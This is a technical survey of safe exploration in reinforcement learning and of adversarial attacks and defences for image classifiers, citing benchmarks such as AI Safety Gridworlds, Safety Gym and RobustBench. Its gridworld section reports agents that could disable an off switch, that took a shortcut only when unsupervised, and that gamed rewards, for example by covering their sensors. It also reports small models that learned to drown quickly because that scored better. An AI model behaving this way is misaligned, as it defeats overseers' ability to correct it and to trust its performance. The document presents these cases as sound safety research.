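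Engineers often make exploration safer by hard-coding an override, such as a routine that makes a helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. That works if there are only a few ways to fail and the engineers know all of them, which is unlikely for an agent that runs a power grid. But even a little prior knowledge can help an agent explore more safely. *Concrete Problems* gives the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and can buy a book about them instead of a tiger.

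### Six routes and what each one needs

*Concrete Problems* called safe exploration arguably the most studied problem on its list and described six general approaches. Risk-sensitive methods change the agent's objective from maximizing expected reward to improving the worst case, keeping the probability of very bad results low, or reducing variance. In 2016 researchers had not yet tested these methods with deep neural networks. A more basic difficulty is that an agent needs data about bad outcomes to estimate how likely they are. In a 2019 OpenAI paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei added that a risk measure on a single reward mixes up safety with task performance, because slow work and an injured colleague both show up as low reward.

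Demonstrations and simulators let an agent gain early experience without doing harm. An agent can copy an expert and then explore only small departures from what the expert did, but recordings of good pilots, for example, rarely show how to recover from situations that good pilots avoid. In a simulator, the agent can crash any number of times. Amodei and colleagues expected that some real-world exploration would always be necessary, because no simulator captures a complex situation perfectly. They suggested that agents learn about dangers in simulation and then act more cautiously in the real world.

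Bounded exploration lets the agent act freely within a region where even its worst action does limited harm. A quadcopter high above the ground can try almost anything, since there is time for a person or another program to rescue it. This approach requires knowing where the safe region ends. One definition of safety requires that the agent can always return to where it was. Ray and colleagues objected that this rules out good irreversible actions along with bad ones. A cooking robot, for example, could never crack an egg. A related approach allows any action from which a trusted policy could recover. A helicopter may dive towards the ground as long as the trusted policy can pull out in time, but a faulty model of the helicopter can lead the agent to attempt a dive that ends in a crash.

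The last approach is for the agent to ask a person before doing anything risky. The agent may need to take exploratory actions too often or too quickly for anyone to check. It also needs something safe to do while it waits, and it has to judge which actions are risky enough to ask about. Human checks therefore depend on the same ability to recognise unfamiliar situations that the detection researchers were trying to develop. All six approaches rely on knowledge that someone else has supplied, whether as a demonstration, a simulator, a boundary or an answer, so none of them makes a completely ignorant agent safe.

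### Limiting the expected cost

Ray and colleagues proposed that the field should standardise on constrained reinforcement learning, which keeps harm separate from reward. At each step the agent receives a reward and also a cost, which might be 1 whenever it touches something fragile and 0 otherwise. Let $J_r(\pi)$ be the expected total reward in an episode and $J_c(\pi)$ the expected total cost. The task is then

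$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le d$$

where the designer chooses the limit $d$.

The alternative is to subtract a fixed penalty for harm from the reward. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement that accompanied the paper, explains the difference with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. To put numbers on it, suppose careful driving completes 10 trips a day without a collision, while reckless driving completes 14 with one collision. At $20 a trip and $50 a collision, reckless driving earns $230 and careful driving $200. The fine has to exceed $80 before careful driving pays better, and if fares rise to $30, it has to exceed $120. With a constraint, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate instead, and the algorithm adjusts the fine. Lagrangian methods do this by maximising

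$$J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,(J_c(\pi)-d)$$

and raising the fine, $\lambda$, whenever the cost is above the limit.

Some alignment researchers doubted that separating costs from rewards helps much, because a designer can get a cost function wrong as easily as a reward function. Ray and colleagues replied that an agent can learn costs from human feedback, just as it can learn rewards. They also conjectured that a rule against hitting people would transfer between tasks better than a reward for assembling a particular widget.

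A limit on average cost can still permit a rare disaster. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give an example with a limit of 25. A policy with a cost of 0 in 90 episodes and 100 in the other 10 has an average cost of 10, well within the limit. By the same arithmetic, one episode in 1,000 could have a cost of 25,000 if all the others had a cost of 0. If a cost of 25,000 represents a death, a policy that causes one death in every thousand episodes satisfies the constraint. *SteinGate* (2026) starts from the same objection and proposes a training method that gives more weight to bad episodes.

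The constraint also doesn't cover the agent's behavior during training, so an agent that meets the limit at the end of training may have broken it thousands of times before then.

### AI Safety Gridworlds

*Concrete Problems* had suggested building a set of toy environments with many different pitfalls that a careful agent could foresee. In January 2017, Amodei's *Opportunities for Practical Safety Research in OpenAI Universe* presented safe exploration and distributional shift as subjects for practical experiments on OpenAI's training platform. DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* followed in November. Its environments are grids of at most 10 by 10 cells, in which an agent moves one cell at a time. In most of them, the agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step.

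| Problem | What happens in the grid |
|---|---|
| Safe interruptibility | The agent can press a button that disables its off switch |
| Side effects | The short route pushes a box into a corner, where it gets stuck |
| Absent supervisor | A shortcut brings punishment only when a supervisor is present |
| Reward gaming | A boat can score by going back and forth over one marker; a gardener can put a bucket over its head so that all the tomatoes look watered |
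| Self-modification | Drinking whisky makes most of the agent's later moves random |
| Distributional shift | The bridge over a lava lake is one cell away from where it was in training |
| Adversaries | Somebody else decides which of two boxes holds the reward |
| Safe exploration | A robot that breaks in water has to cross an island |

Each world also has a performance function, hidden from the agent, that scores its behavior by what the designers actually want. In the absent supervisor world, for example, it subtracts 30 points for every use of the shortcut, whether or not the supervisor is there. The first four rows of the table list the specification problems, where this hidden score differs from the reward, and the last four list the robustness problems.

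Leike and colleagues trained two standard agents of the time, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each world. Both took the shortcut when unsupervised, and both wore the bucket. The researchers expected this because neither algorithm had any information about the hidden function.

In the robustness problems, the agents were trained on the same reward used to score them, but they still did badly. In the lava world, they trained with the bridge in one place and were then tested with it moved one cell up or down. The best possible score is about 40. Rainbow averaged −72.5 and A2C −78.5, even though the researchers had discarded the worst quarter of the training runs. Some agents ran straight into the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for a whole episode. Training with the bridge in many positions would probably have helped, but Leike and colleagues ruled that out because the test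 world would then have been familiar.

In the island environment, both agents learned to reach the goal, and a test of their finished policies would have shown few problems. But each agent entered the water more than 100 times during training, when the intended behaviour was to stay out of it from the start. Although the agents had access to their distance from the water at every step, neither algorithm had a way to use it as a constraint.

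Leike and colleagues argued that robustness problems deserve lower priority than problems with a faulty reward, because an agent that seeks reward has an incentive to become more robust. The island results show a limit to this argument, since both agents eventually learned from the reward to avoid the water, but only after they had broken the robot many times.

In the adversary problem, the agent enters one of three rooms and chooses between two boxes, one of which holds a reward. In one room a friend predicts the agent's choice from its past choices and puts the reward there. In another, a foe puts the reward in the box the agent is least likely to choose, and in the third the placement is random. Leike and colleagues cited research on altered images as related work, but the foe changes nothing that the agent sees, so there is no altered input whose size a norm could measure. An image classifier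 under attack only has to keep its answer, whereas any fixed answer soon becomes wrong against the foe, and the agent has to be unpredictable. (An opponent in Go also responds to how a program plays, rather than altering its view of the board.)

A2C learned to choose at random and did almost as well as possible in all three rooms. In the foe's room, Rainbow instead relied on its random exploratory moves, walking into the wall above it until one of them sent it left or right. This worked until the training schedule cut random moves to 1 percent, after which the agent spent most of its time at the wall.

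### Safety Gym

Ray and colleagues pointed out that only one of the gridworlds tests safe exploration. Their test suite, Safety Gym, has 18 environments for it in a physics simulator. A simple point-like robot, a wheeled car or a four-legged "Doggo" has to reach a goal, press the right button or push a box to a target. On the way it has to avoid dangerous areas, fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons or moving "gremlins", depending on the environment. Each combination of robot and task has two versions with different densities of obstacles, and nine more environments have no constraints. The layout changes at random in every episode, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a route.

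An episode lasts 1,000 steps, each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost, and the limit on expected cost is 25. Ray and colleagues measured the final reward, the final cost and the cost rate, which is the average cost per step over all of training. They tested PPO and TRPO, two standard algorithms that ignore cost, and a Lagrangian version of each. They also tested CPO, which is designed to satisfy constraints at every update. The figures below are averages over the 18 environments, relative to PPO.

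| Algorithm | Reward | Cost above the limit | Cost rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |

The Lagrangian methods came close to the limit but gave up most of the reward. On Doggo, one earned 5 percent of PPO's reward and the other earned none, although the same robot learned to walk well when costs didn't count. CPO did worse at meeting the limit than the simpler Lagrangian methods, which contradicted an earlier result. Ray and colleagues attributed this to approximation errors in CPO and cautioned that they had tuned all the algorithms by hand.

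OpenAI hoped for algorithms that would allow, for example, "a self-driving car that can learn to avoid accidents" without having any. Safety Gym's baselines fell far short of this. Training for the two simpler robots lasted 10 million steps, so a run that stayed exactly at the limit on unsafe steps throughout would still include 250,000 of them. Ray and colleagues considered this unavoidable for learners that keep neither a model of the environment nor a store of past experience, because they must repeatedly encounter danger to learn about it.

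### Tails and guarantees in 2026

Seven years later, a policy with a low average cost can still have episodes far above the limit. Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard algorithms on navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a newer benchmark with the same kinds of task and the same limit of 25. They ran each finished policy for 100 episodes and averaged the ten with the highest cost. That average was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit, depending on the algorithm and the task. On one task, CPO's average cost was 19 over all episodes, which appears safe, but 139 over the worst ten. It also barely performed the task, earning a reward of 2.9 while three other algorithms earned about 25.

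Tetteh and Fleming then tried four kinds of stricter constraint, some aimed directly at the worst episodes. On the navigation tasks, the reward collapsed before the worst episodes came within the limit. Several methods did meet the stricter standard on tasks in which a simulated body has to move without exceeding a speed limit. The researchers suggest that this is because safe episodes with a high reward are common in the speed tasks but rare among dense obstacles. That is plausible, but the successes and failures split entirely by task type, so some other difference between the tasks could be responsible.

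Other researchers have concentrated on staying safe during training. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, develop the trusted policy idea into an algorithm called SOOPER. It starts with a cautious policy, learned from old data or in a simulator, and builds a model of its surroundings as it goes. Before each action it checks whether

$$c_{<t}+\gamma^t\,Q(s_t,a_t)<d$$

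where $c_{<t}$ is the cost so far, $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1, and $Q$ is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then handing control to the cautious policy. The estimate rises when the model is unsure. Ignoring the discount, suppose the limit is 25 and the agent has already incurred a cost of 10. An action with an estimated cost of 12 may go ahead, because the total is 22. If uncertainty adds another 5, the total is 27 and the cautious policy takes over. The agent tries out riskier behaviour only inside its learned model.

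Wendl and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every training episode. The proof assumes that the cautious policy is safe, that the surroundings respond smoothly to the agent's actions, and that the model's uncertainty is accurate. In practice, SOOPER measures uncertainty by how much the predictions of several neural networks differ, and those predictions can match and still be wrong. Even so, SOOPER stayed within the limit on all five simulated tasks with changed dynamics. It also learned on a real remote-controlled race car that had to steer around three tyres, and roughly doubled the cautious policy's reward without exceeding the limit. The guarantee covers only expected cost, so it doesn't rule out a rare episode with a very high cost. Wendl and colleagues list stricter constraints on particular states and learning from a single run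 without resets as open problems.

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives another guarantee, for an algorithm that takes such small steps that no update uses more than half of the estimated safety margin. With probability at least $1-T\delta$, every policy the algorithm tries stays within the constraints, where $T$ is the number of updates and $\delta$ is a failure probability that the designer sets. To guarantee a total risk of at most 1 percent over 1,000 updates, $\delta$ has to be at most 0.00001.

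### Language models in the gridworlds and beyond

Language models acquire a great deal of knowledge from their training text before they enter a test environment. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* tested four models from 2025 on text versions of the gridworlds, without explaining the rules or the goal. All four crossed the island almost perfectly on the first attempt, and they did fairly well in the friend-or-foe environment. But in the lava world with the moved bridge, they scored between −55 and −7, when the best possible score was about 40. In one failed episode, GPT-5-mini miscalculated its position as level with the gap and moved up into the lava.

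Reinforcement learning could also make the models' behavior worse. When the researchers trained small Qwen models on the island, most learned to head for the water. They lost a point for each step, so drowning quickly scored better than wandering without finding the goal. In one run, the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, learned to reach the goal instead, but this result was not consistent across runs.

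*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) had more success with stronger models that reflect on simple warnings of danger and write rules for themselves. With this method, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached a median of zero warnings in all five test worlds and Gemini 3 Flash in four. The agent still has to trigger a few warnings before it can learn from them, so the method is acceptable only if early mistakes are harmless.

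Agents that send email, delete files or place orders don't meet that condition. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, therefore says that developers must train such agents on a copy of a website, never on the live one, because exploration could otherwise "fire an irreversible action ten thousand times at 3 a.m." After training, it says, a person should confirm any action that is irreversible or has a large impact. This combines two of the routes from 2016, simulation and human checks. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes related tools, including ToolEmu, in which one language model imitates the software that another is using, and POLAR, which blocks actions that are hard to reverse. Imitated software can reveal a dangerous action without harming anyone, but only if it reproduces the consequence that makes the action dangerous.

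## How the norm-bounded threat model is defined, attacked, defended and scored

In research on norm-bounded attacks, one short formula covers everything the attacker may do. This makes the problem much narrower than preventing harm by an agent that sends email or places orders, which can do harm in ways nobody thought to list. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019), a guide to testing defences, describes a threat model by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

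The attacker usually tries to make the classifier give any wrong label, but in a "targeted" attack tries to produce a particular one. The threat model also assumes a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its parameters and the details of any defence. Carlini and colleagues justify this assumption with Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when its enemies know how it works. The defender may keep a small, easily replaced secret, such as freshly drawn random numbers, but may not keep the method itself secret.

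As for capabilities, the attacker receives an ordinary test picture $x$ with correct label $y$ and may add any change $\delta$ whose norm is at most epsilon. To search for a harmful change, the attacker needs a number to increase. This is the loss, $L(\theta,x,y)$, which measures how badly a network with internal numbers $\theta$ does on the picture. The most common choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The attacker's problem is then

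$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

The most popular version uses CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in total. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the usual L-infinity limit of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower every value by up to 8. Each value therefore has up to 17 possible settings, which allows about $10^{3780}$ versions of a single photograph. That is too many to check individually, so both attackers and defenders need shortcuts.

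### One step along the gradient

The simplest shortcut comes from a linear classifier. Suppose it computes a score $s(x)=w\cdot x+b$, where $w$ holds one weight for each input, and answers "cat" if the score is positive. A change $\delta$ moves the score by

$$s(x+\delta)-s(x)=\sum_i w_i\,\delta_i$$

Each term is largest when $\delta_i$ has the full size $\epsilon$ and the same sign as $w_i$. The largest possible rise is therefore

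$$\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|=\epsilon\,\|w\|_1$$

and the opposite change lowers the score by the same amount. With 3,072 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and an epsilon of 8/255, this comes to 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96.

Random noise of the same size changes the score far less. If a coin toss decides whether each input value moves up or down by 8/255, most of the effects cancel, and the score moves with a standard deviation of 0.01 × 8/255 × √3,072, or about 0.017. The attack would change the label of a cat picture with a score of 0.5, but random noise would have to lower the score by 29 standard deviations to do the same. The attack moves the score √3,072, or about 55, times as far as typical noise does. For the larger pictures in ImageNet, with 150,528 values, the factor is 388. An attacker can therefore change the score a lot by making tiny changes to each pixel, provided there are many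 pixels.

A neural network isn't linear, but over a short enough distance its loss changes almost as if it were. The slope for each input is the gradient, $\nabla_x L$, which a computer can find for all the inputs in one pass back through the network. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used this in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* to define the fast gradient sign method:

$$\delta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

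On a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, this change raised the error rate from 1.6 to 99 percent at an epsilon of 0.25. People can still read the altered digits, because MNIST pixels are nearly all ink or no ink. A neural network trained on all ten digits misread 89.4 percent of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent. Another network, trained on digits with random noise of the same size, did little better, misreading 86.2 percent. But for a network trained on a mixture of normal digits and digits altered to fool its current version, the error under attack fell to 17.9 percent.

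Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy took the success of their method as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by following a network's output along the straight line from an image to its altered version. The output's slope changed many times along this line, more often than along lines in random directions. So the gradient can point towards an error even where the method's linear approximation is poor, but a single large step is unlikely to find the most harmful change.

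### Many steps, and training against them

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. With their settings for CIFAR-10, it works like this:

1. Start from a random picture within 8 steps of brightness of the original at every value.
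2. Compute the gradient of the loss and move every value by 2 steps in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If any value is now more than 8 steps from the original, move it back to 8. This is the "projection".
4. Repeat from step 2.

In symbols, with $\alpha$ for the step size and $\Pi$ for the projection,

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big)$$

A search like this can stop where no small step raises the loss, even though a different change would raise it much more. Mądry and colleagues checked for this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several pictures. The searches ended at many different altered pictures, but the final losses were close together, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, so a network that resists PGD should resist all such attacks.

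They then put attack and defence into a single formula:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

The attacker solves the inner problem by choosing the worst change to each picture. The defender solves the outer problem by choosing network weights that keep the average loss low despite those changes. For each batch of training pictures, adversarial training runs PGD against the current network to alter the pictures, then adjusts the network to reduce the loss on the altered versions. Danskin's theorem gives conditions under which this adjustment also reduces the worst-case loss. Neural networks don't meet the conditions exactly, and PGD finds only an approximate worst case, but the loss fell steadily in practice.

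The method takes a lot of computation because every training step includes a whole attack. It also needs a large network. Small ones that Mądry and colleagues trained this way gave the same label to every picture. Training with the fast gradient sign method instead takes less computation, but it did not work at these values of epsilon, since networks learned to handle its narrow set of changes and had no resistance to PGD.

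Their adversarially trained MNIST network kept 89.3 percent accuracy under the strongest attack they tried, at an epsilon of 0.3. CIFAR-10 was much harder:

| Attack on the CIFAR-10 network | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3 |
| Fast gradient sign method | 56.1 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8 |

The same architecture reached 95.2 percent on unaltered pictures after ordinary training, so the defence lowered clean accuracy by about 8 points. Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result "far from satisfactory" but thought secure networks were "within reach". They published the code and invited others to attack their models.

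### Why a failed attack proves little

The CIFAR-10 network is the same in every row of the table, so its accuracy falls only because the attacks get stronger. An attack may fail on an image because no allowed change causes a misclassification, or because the search missed one that does. Both cases count as successes for the defence, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

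Testing more pictures doesn't solve this. A few thousand random examples give a good estimate of average accuracy, but Carlini and colleagues point out that random tests can hardly distinguish a system that never fails from one that fails one time in a billion. A million tests would have less than a 0.1 percent chance of finding the failure. An attacker who searches for it may find it quickly, but only if the search suits the particular defence.

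A defence can make the search fail without removing the network's errors. Researchers call this gradient masking. Suppose a network gives the right label a score of 5 and the only other label a score of 3. The softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 88 and 12 percent. If the designer multiplies every score by 100, the network still gives the same answer to every picture, but the difference between the scores grows from 2 to 200. At the usual precision, a computer rounds the probabilities to exactly 1 and 0, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, although the same changes to the picture would still cause errors.

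In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) examined a published CIFAR-10 model whose gradient was zero at almost every input value, so PGD had little effect on it. Dividing the model's scores by a constant made the attack much more effective.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, looked for masking in nine defences that a leading machine learning conference, ICLR, had accepted that year. All nine papers argued that their methods worked against an attacker with full knowledge, and none offered a proof. Seven of the defences relied on masking, which arose in several ways:

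- Some defences first passed the picture through an operation with no useful gradient, as rounding would be. Athalye and colleagues ran the operation normally but treated it as if it did nothing when they computed the gradient. Since the operation changed the picture very little, the result was accurate enough to guide an attack.
- Others changed the picture or the network at random, so the gradient differed each time. The attack averages it over many random draws.
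- Others put the picture through a long loop of computation that made the gradient shrink to nothing or grow out of control. The attack searches over a different variable, chosen so that the gradient doesn't have to pass through the loop.

Athalye and colleagues used these techniques to cut the accuracy of six defences to between 0 and 9 percent, while staying within the size limits in the original papers. Three of the six papers had proposed combining their method with adversarial training, but these figures are for the method alone. The seventh defence kept 55 percent accuracy on MNIST. The two defences that didn't rely on masking were both forms of adversarial training. The method of Mądry and colleagues kept 47 percent on CIFAR-10, and the other kept 15 percent at half the epsilon.

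Some signs of masking are easy to check for. Many small steps should do more damage than one large step, and an attacker with full knowledge should do at least as well as one without it. The attack's success rate should also rise with epsilon and reach 100 percent when the size of the change is unlimited. Mądry and colleagues noticed an earlier paper that reported 70 percent accuracy at an epsilon of 0.7. Since brightness runs from 0 to 1, a change of 0.5 per value is enough to turn every picture the same uniform grey, and no classifier can label identical grey pictures correctly 70 percent of the time. The attack in that paper must have missed most of the harmful changes.

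Carlini and colleagues concluded that the designers of a defence have to try hard to break it themselves, with "adaptive" attacks built for its mechanism. Running existing attacks with their default settings isn't enough, because the attacks' inventors tuned them on older defences. Croce and Hein found that some researchers who tried to follow this advice still overestimated the robustness of their defences.

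### Certificates from random noise

Certified robustness removes the need to trust an attack by proving that no change within the bound can alter the network's answer on a given picture. By 2019, methods that could determine exactly whether such a change exists worked only on networks with up to about 100,000 internal units. Methods that need less computation sometimes fail to certify a picture that is in fact safe, and most of these also did not work on networks large enough for ImageNet.

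Randomised smoothing gets around the problem by changing the classifier. It takes any base classifier $f$, adds random Gaussian noise to the picture many times, and returns the label that $f$ gives most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker would have to move the picture to change this majority answer. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise at each value, $p_A$ the probability of the most common label and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. The answer stays the same for every change with an L2 length below

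$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the curve below it.

Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5 and $f$ labels 90 percent of the noisy copies "cat" and 10 percent "dog". The two points on the bell curve are 1.28 and −1.28, so $R$ is 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64.

This works because the noisy copies form a cloud centred on the original picture, and changing the picture shifts the whole cloud by the same amount. The worst arrangement for the defender is a flat boundary directly across the attacker's path, with all the "dog" copies beyond it. If 10 percent of the cloud lies beyond the boundary, the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from the centre, a distance of 0.64. If the attacker moves the picture by 0.5, about 61 percent of the copies are still on the "cat" side. The majority changes only when the centre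 of the cloud reaches the boundary. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from the two probabilities alone, because some base classifier has this worst arrangement.

The proof makes no assumptions about $f$, so it works for networks of any size. But nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a large network. Cohen and colleagues estimated a lower limit for it from 100,000 noisy copies, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet picture and left up to a 0.1 percent chance that a certificate was wrong. They also had to train the base network on noisy pictures, since ordinary networks read them badly. More noise makes larger radii possible but hides more of the picture:

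| Noise ($\sigma$) | Clean accuracy on ImageNet (%) | L2 radius | Certified accuracy at that radius (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67 | 0.5 | 49 |
| 0.50 | 57 | 1.0 | 37 |
| 0.50 | 57 | 2.0 | 19 |
| 1.00 | 44 | 3.0 | 12 |

These radii are small for pictures of this size. An L2 length of 0.5, spread evenly over 150,528 values, changes each by only a third of one brightness step. The usual L-infinity limit for ImageNet is 4 steps at every value, which allows an L2 length of up to about 6. A certificate also proves only that the answer stays the same, so a smoothed classifier can have a certified wrong answer. (The certified accuracies in the table count only correct ones.)

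### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Since the most accurate defences came without proofs, the field still needed a trustworthy attack. Croce and Hein wanted one with no settings to choose, because people who test their own defences can easily choose bad ones. Their AutoAttack, published in 2020, runs four attacks, and a picture counts towards robust accuracy only if all four fail:

- A version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It begins with large steps of $2\epsilon$ and checks its progress at fixed points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and restarts from the best picture so far.
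- The same search with a different loss, which prevents masking by large scores.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the answer.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients at all. It tries random changes, up to 5,000 per picture, and keeps those that help.

The loss in the second attack is a variant of a simple ratio. If $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ are the three highest scores and the network's answer is right, the ratio is

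$$-\frac{z_1-z_2}{z_1-z_3}$$

For scores of 5, 3 and 1, it is −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change it, so the trick that reduced the cross-entropy gradient to zero has no effect on it.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the accuracy was more than 10 percent lower. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences but did not argue that it was the strongest possible attack. It is still used as that minimum test, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public ranking of defences.

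RobustBench leaves out defences that use randomness or run an optimisation loop on each picture, because its maintainers think these often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. The maintainers also accept results from adaptive attacks and rank models by the lowest accuracy anyone has found. For example, MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations inside an adversarially trained network, reached 75.28 percent under AutoAttack, the highest score for CIFAR-10. An adaptive attack using the gradient approximation of Athalye and colleagues cut this to 73.10 percent, below the 73.71 percent of the same network without MeanSparse. Four published defences at the bottom of the list have robust accuracies between 0 and 1.35 percent.

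One small network on the list has 32.64 percent accuracy under AutoAttack and a proven minimum of 32.24 percent, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two. Its clean accuracy is only 44.73 percent, and models without such a proof have much higher accuracy both on clean inputs and under attack.

### Scores and what they cost

The figures below use an L-infinity epsilon of 8/255 unless the row gives another limit.

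| Test and model | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 94.78 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, method of Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| CIFAR-10, top-ranked model | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 epsilon of 0.5, best AutoAttack score | 95.51 | 87.28 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of thing), top-ranked model | 75.22 | 42.66 |
| ImageNet, epsilon of 4/255, best AutoAttack score | 78.80 | 62.12 |

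The CIFAR-100 figures come from RobustBench's separate ranking for that test. The L2 and ImageNet figures come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a study of how much clean accuracy models lose when they are made robust. Both are for MeanSparse models and were measured with AutoAttack alone. Adaptive attacks have lowered other MeanSparse scores by two or three points, so these two may also be slightly too high.

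The score of Mądry and colleagues' network has fallen only from 45.8 to 44.04 percent since 2017, although attacks are now much better. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used the same basic method to train the top-ranked model, with a much larger network and 300 million synthetic pictures. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists this model in first place, and Bunzel found no RobustBench entries newer than 2024.

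The table understates how much clean accuracy is lost to robustness. Its ordinary network is only about a point more accurate than the top model, but that network is smaller and was trained without the synthetic pictures. The best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5 percent on CIFAR-10, almost 6 points more than the top model. Bunzel also compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same architecture and found the robust ones less accurate on unaltered pictures, by an average of 4 points on CIFAR-10 under L2, 8 under L-infinity, 9 on ImageNet and 14 on CIFAR-100.

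Bartoldson and colleagues estimated human accuracy for comparison with their model's robust accuracy of 73.71 percent. Under AutoAttack, the model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures. Three people labelled the altered versions of those pictures and got about 64 percent right on average. Assuming they would also have correctly labelled every picture the model got right, their accuracy on the full test would be 90.46 percent. This is a rough estimate. The three were researchers on the project, and the attack had targeted the network rather than human vision.

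People did so poorly partly because some of the altered pictures no longer matched their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of them invalid. In some, the attack had blurred the object beyond recognition, and in others it had produced a fairly clear picture of something else, such as a different animal. Under the rules, the right answer stays the same for any change within epsilon, but against a robust network the attack sometimes has to alter the object itself to succeed. Without the 727 pictures, the model's score rises to 79.49 percent and the human estimate to 96.46 percent.

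Scale alone is unlikely to close the remaining gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained hundreds of networks to sort small photographs into ten classes, and measured how robust accuracy grows with network size and with the number and quality of training images. Their curves level off at about 90 percent, close to the estimated human accuracy on the full test. Reaching human performance with the methods of 2024 would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

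## Why so much robustness research adopted the norm-bounded formulation

Around 2024, Nicholas Carlini gave a talk called *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* at a meeting of alignment researchers. He said that adversarial machine learning researchers had written more than 9,000 papers in ten years and made "very limited progress", and he warned his audience not to repeat this. His main example was CIFAR-10 with small changes to each pixel, where scores had levelled off on a task that a five-year-old can do. Researchers were free to choose a different problem, and they seem to have chosen this one mostly because they could test a defence without asking anybody what the altered pictures showed. Competitions, grants and support from people worried about AI safety helped the subject grow, but most of these came later.

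### Labels that cost nothing

In the 2018 lecture, Goodfellow explained the norm bound as a way around a labelling problem. An attacker may send any picture at all, so the ideal test would cover every possible picture. But a test needs right answers, and for object recognition these come from people, who are slow and expensive. A cheaper method is to copy the answer from a nearby picture that already has one. If $x$ shows a 3, every picture within epsilon of it counts as a 3 too:

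$$\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon\quad\Longrightarrow\quad y(x')=y(x)$$

This is label propagation, and it lets a computer mark any number of altered pictures without help.

The norm-bounded formulation saves a great deal of labelling, because it assumes that each altered picture keeps the label of the original. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs, and adversarial training makes a new altered version of each one on every pass through the data, so 200 passes produce 10 million pictures. A person who labelled one every two seconds, for 2,000 hours a year, would need almost three years to label them all. The next network would need new labels, because the attack would alter the pictures differently.

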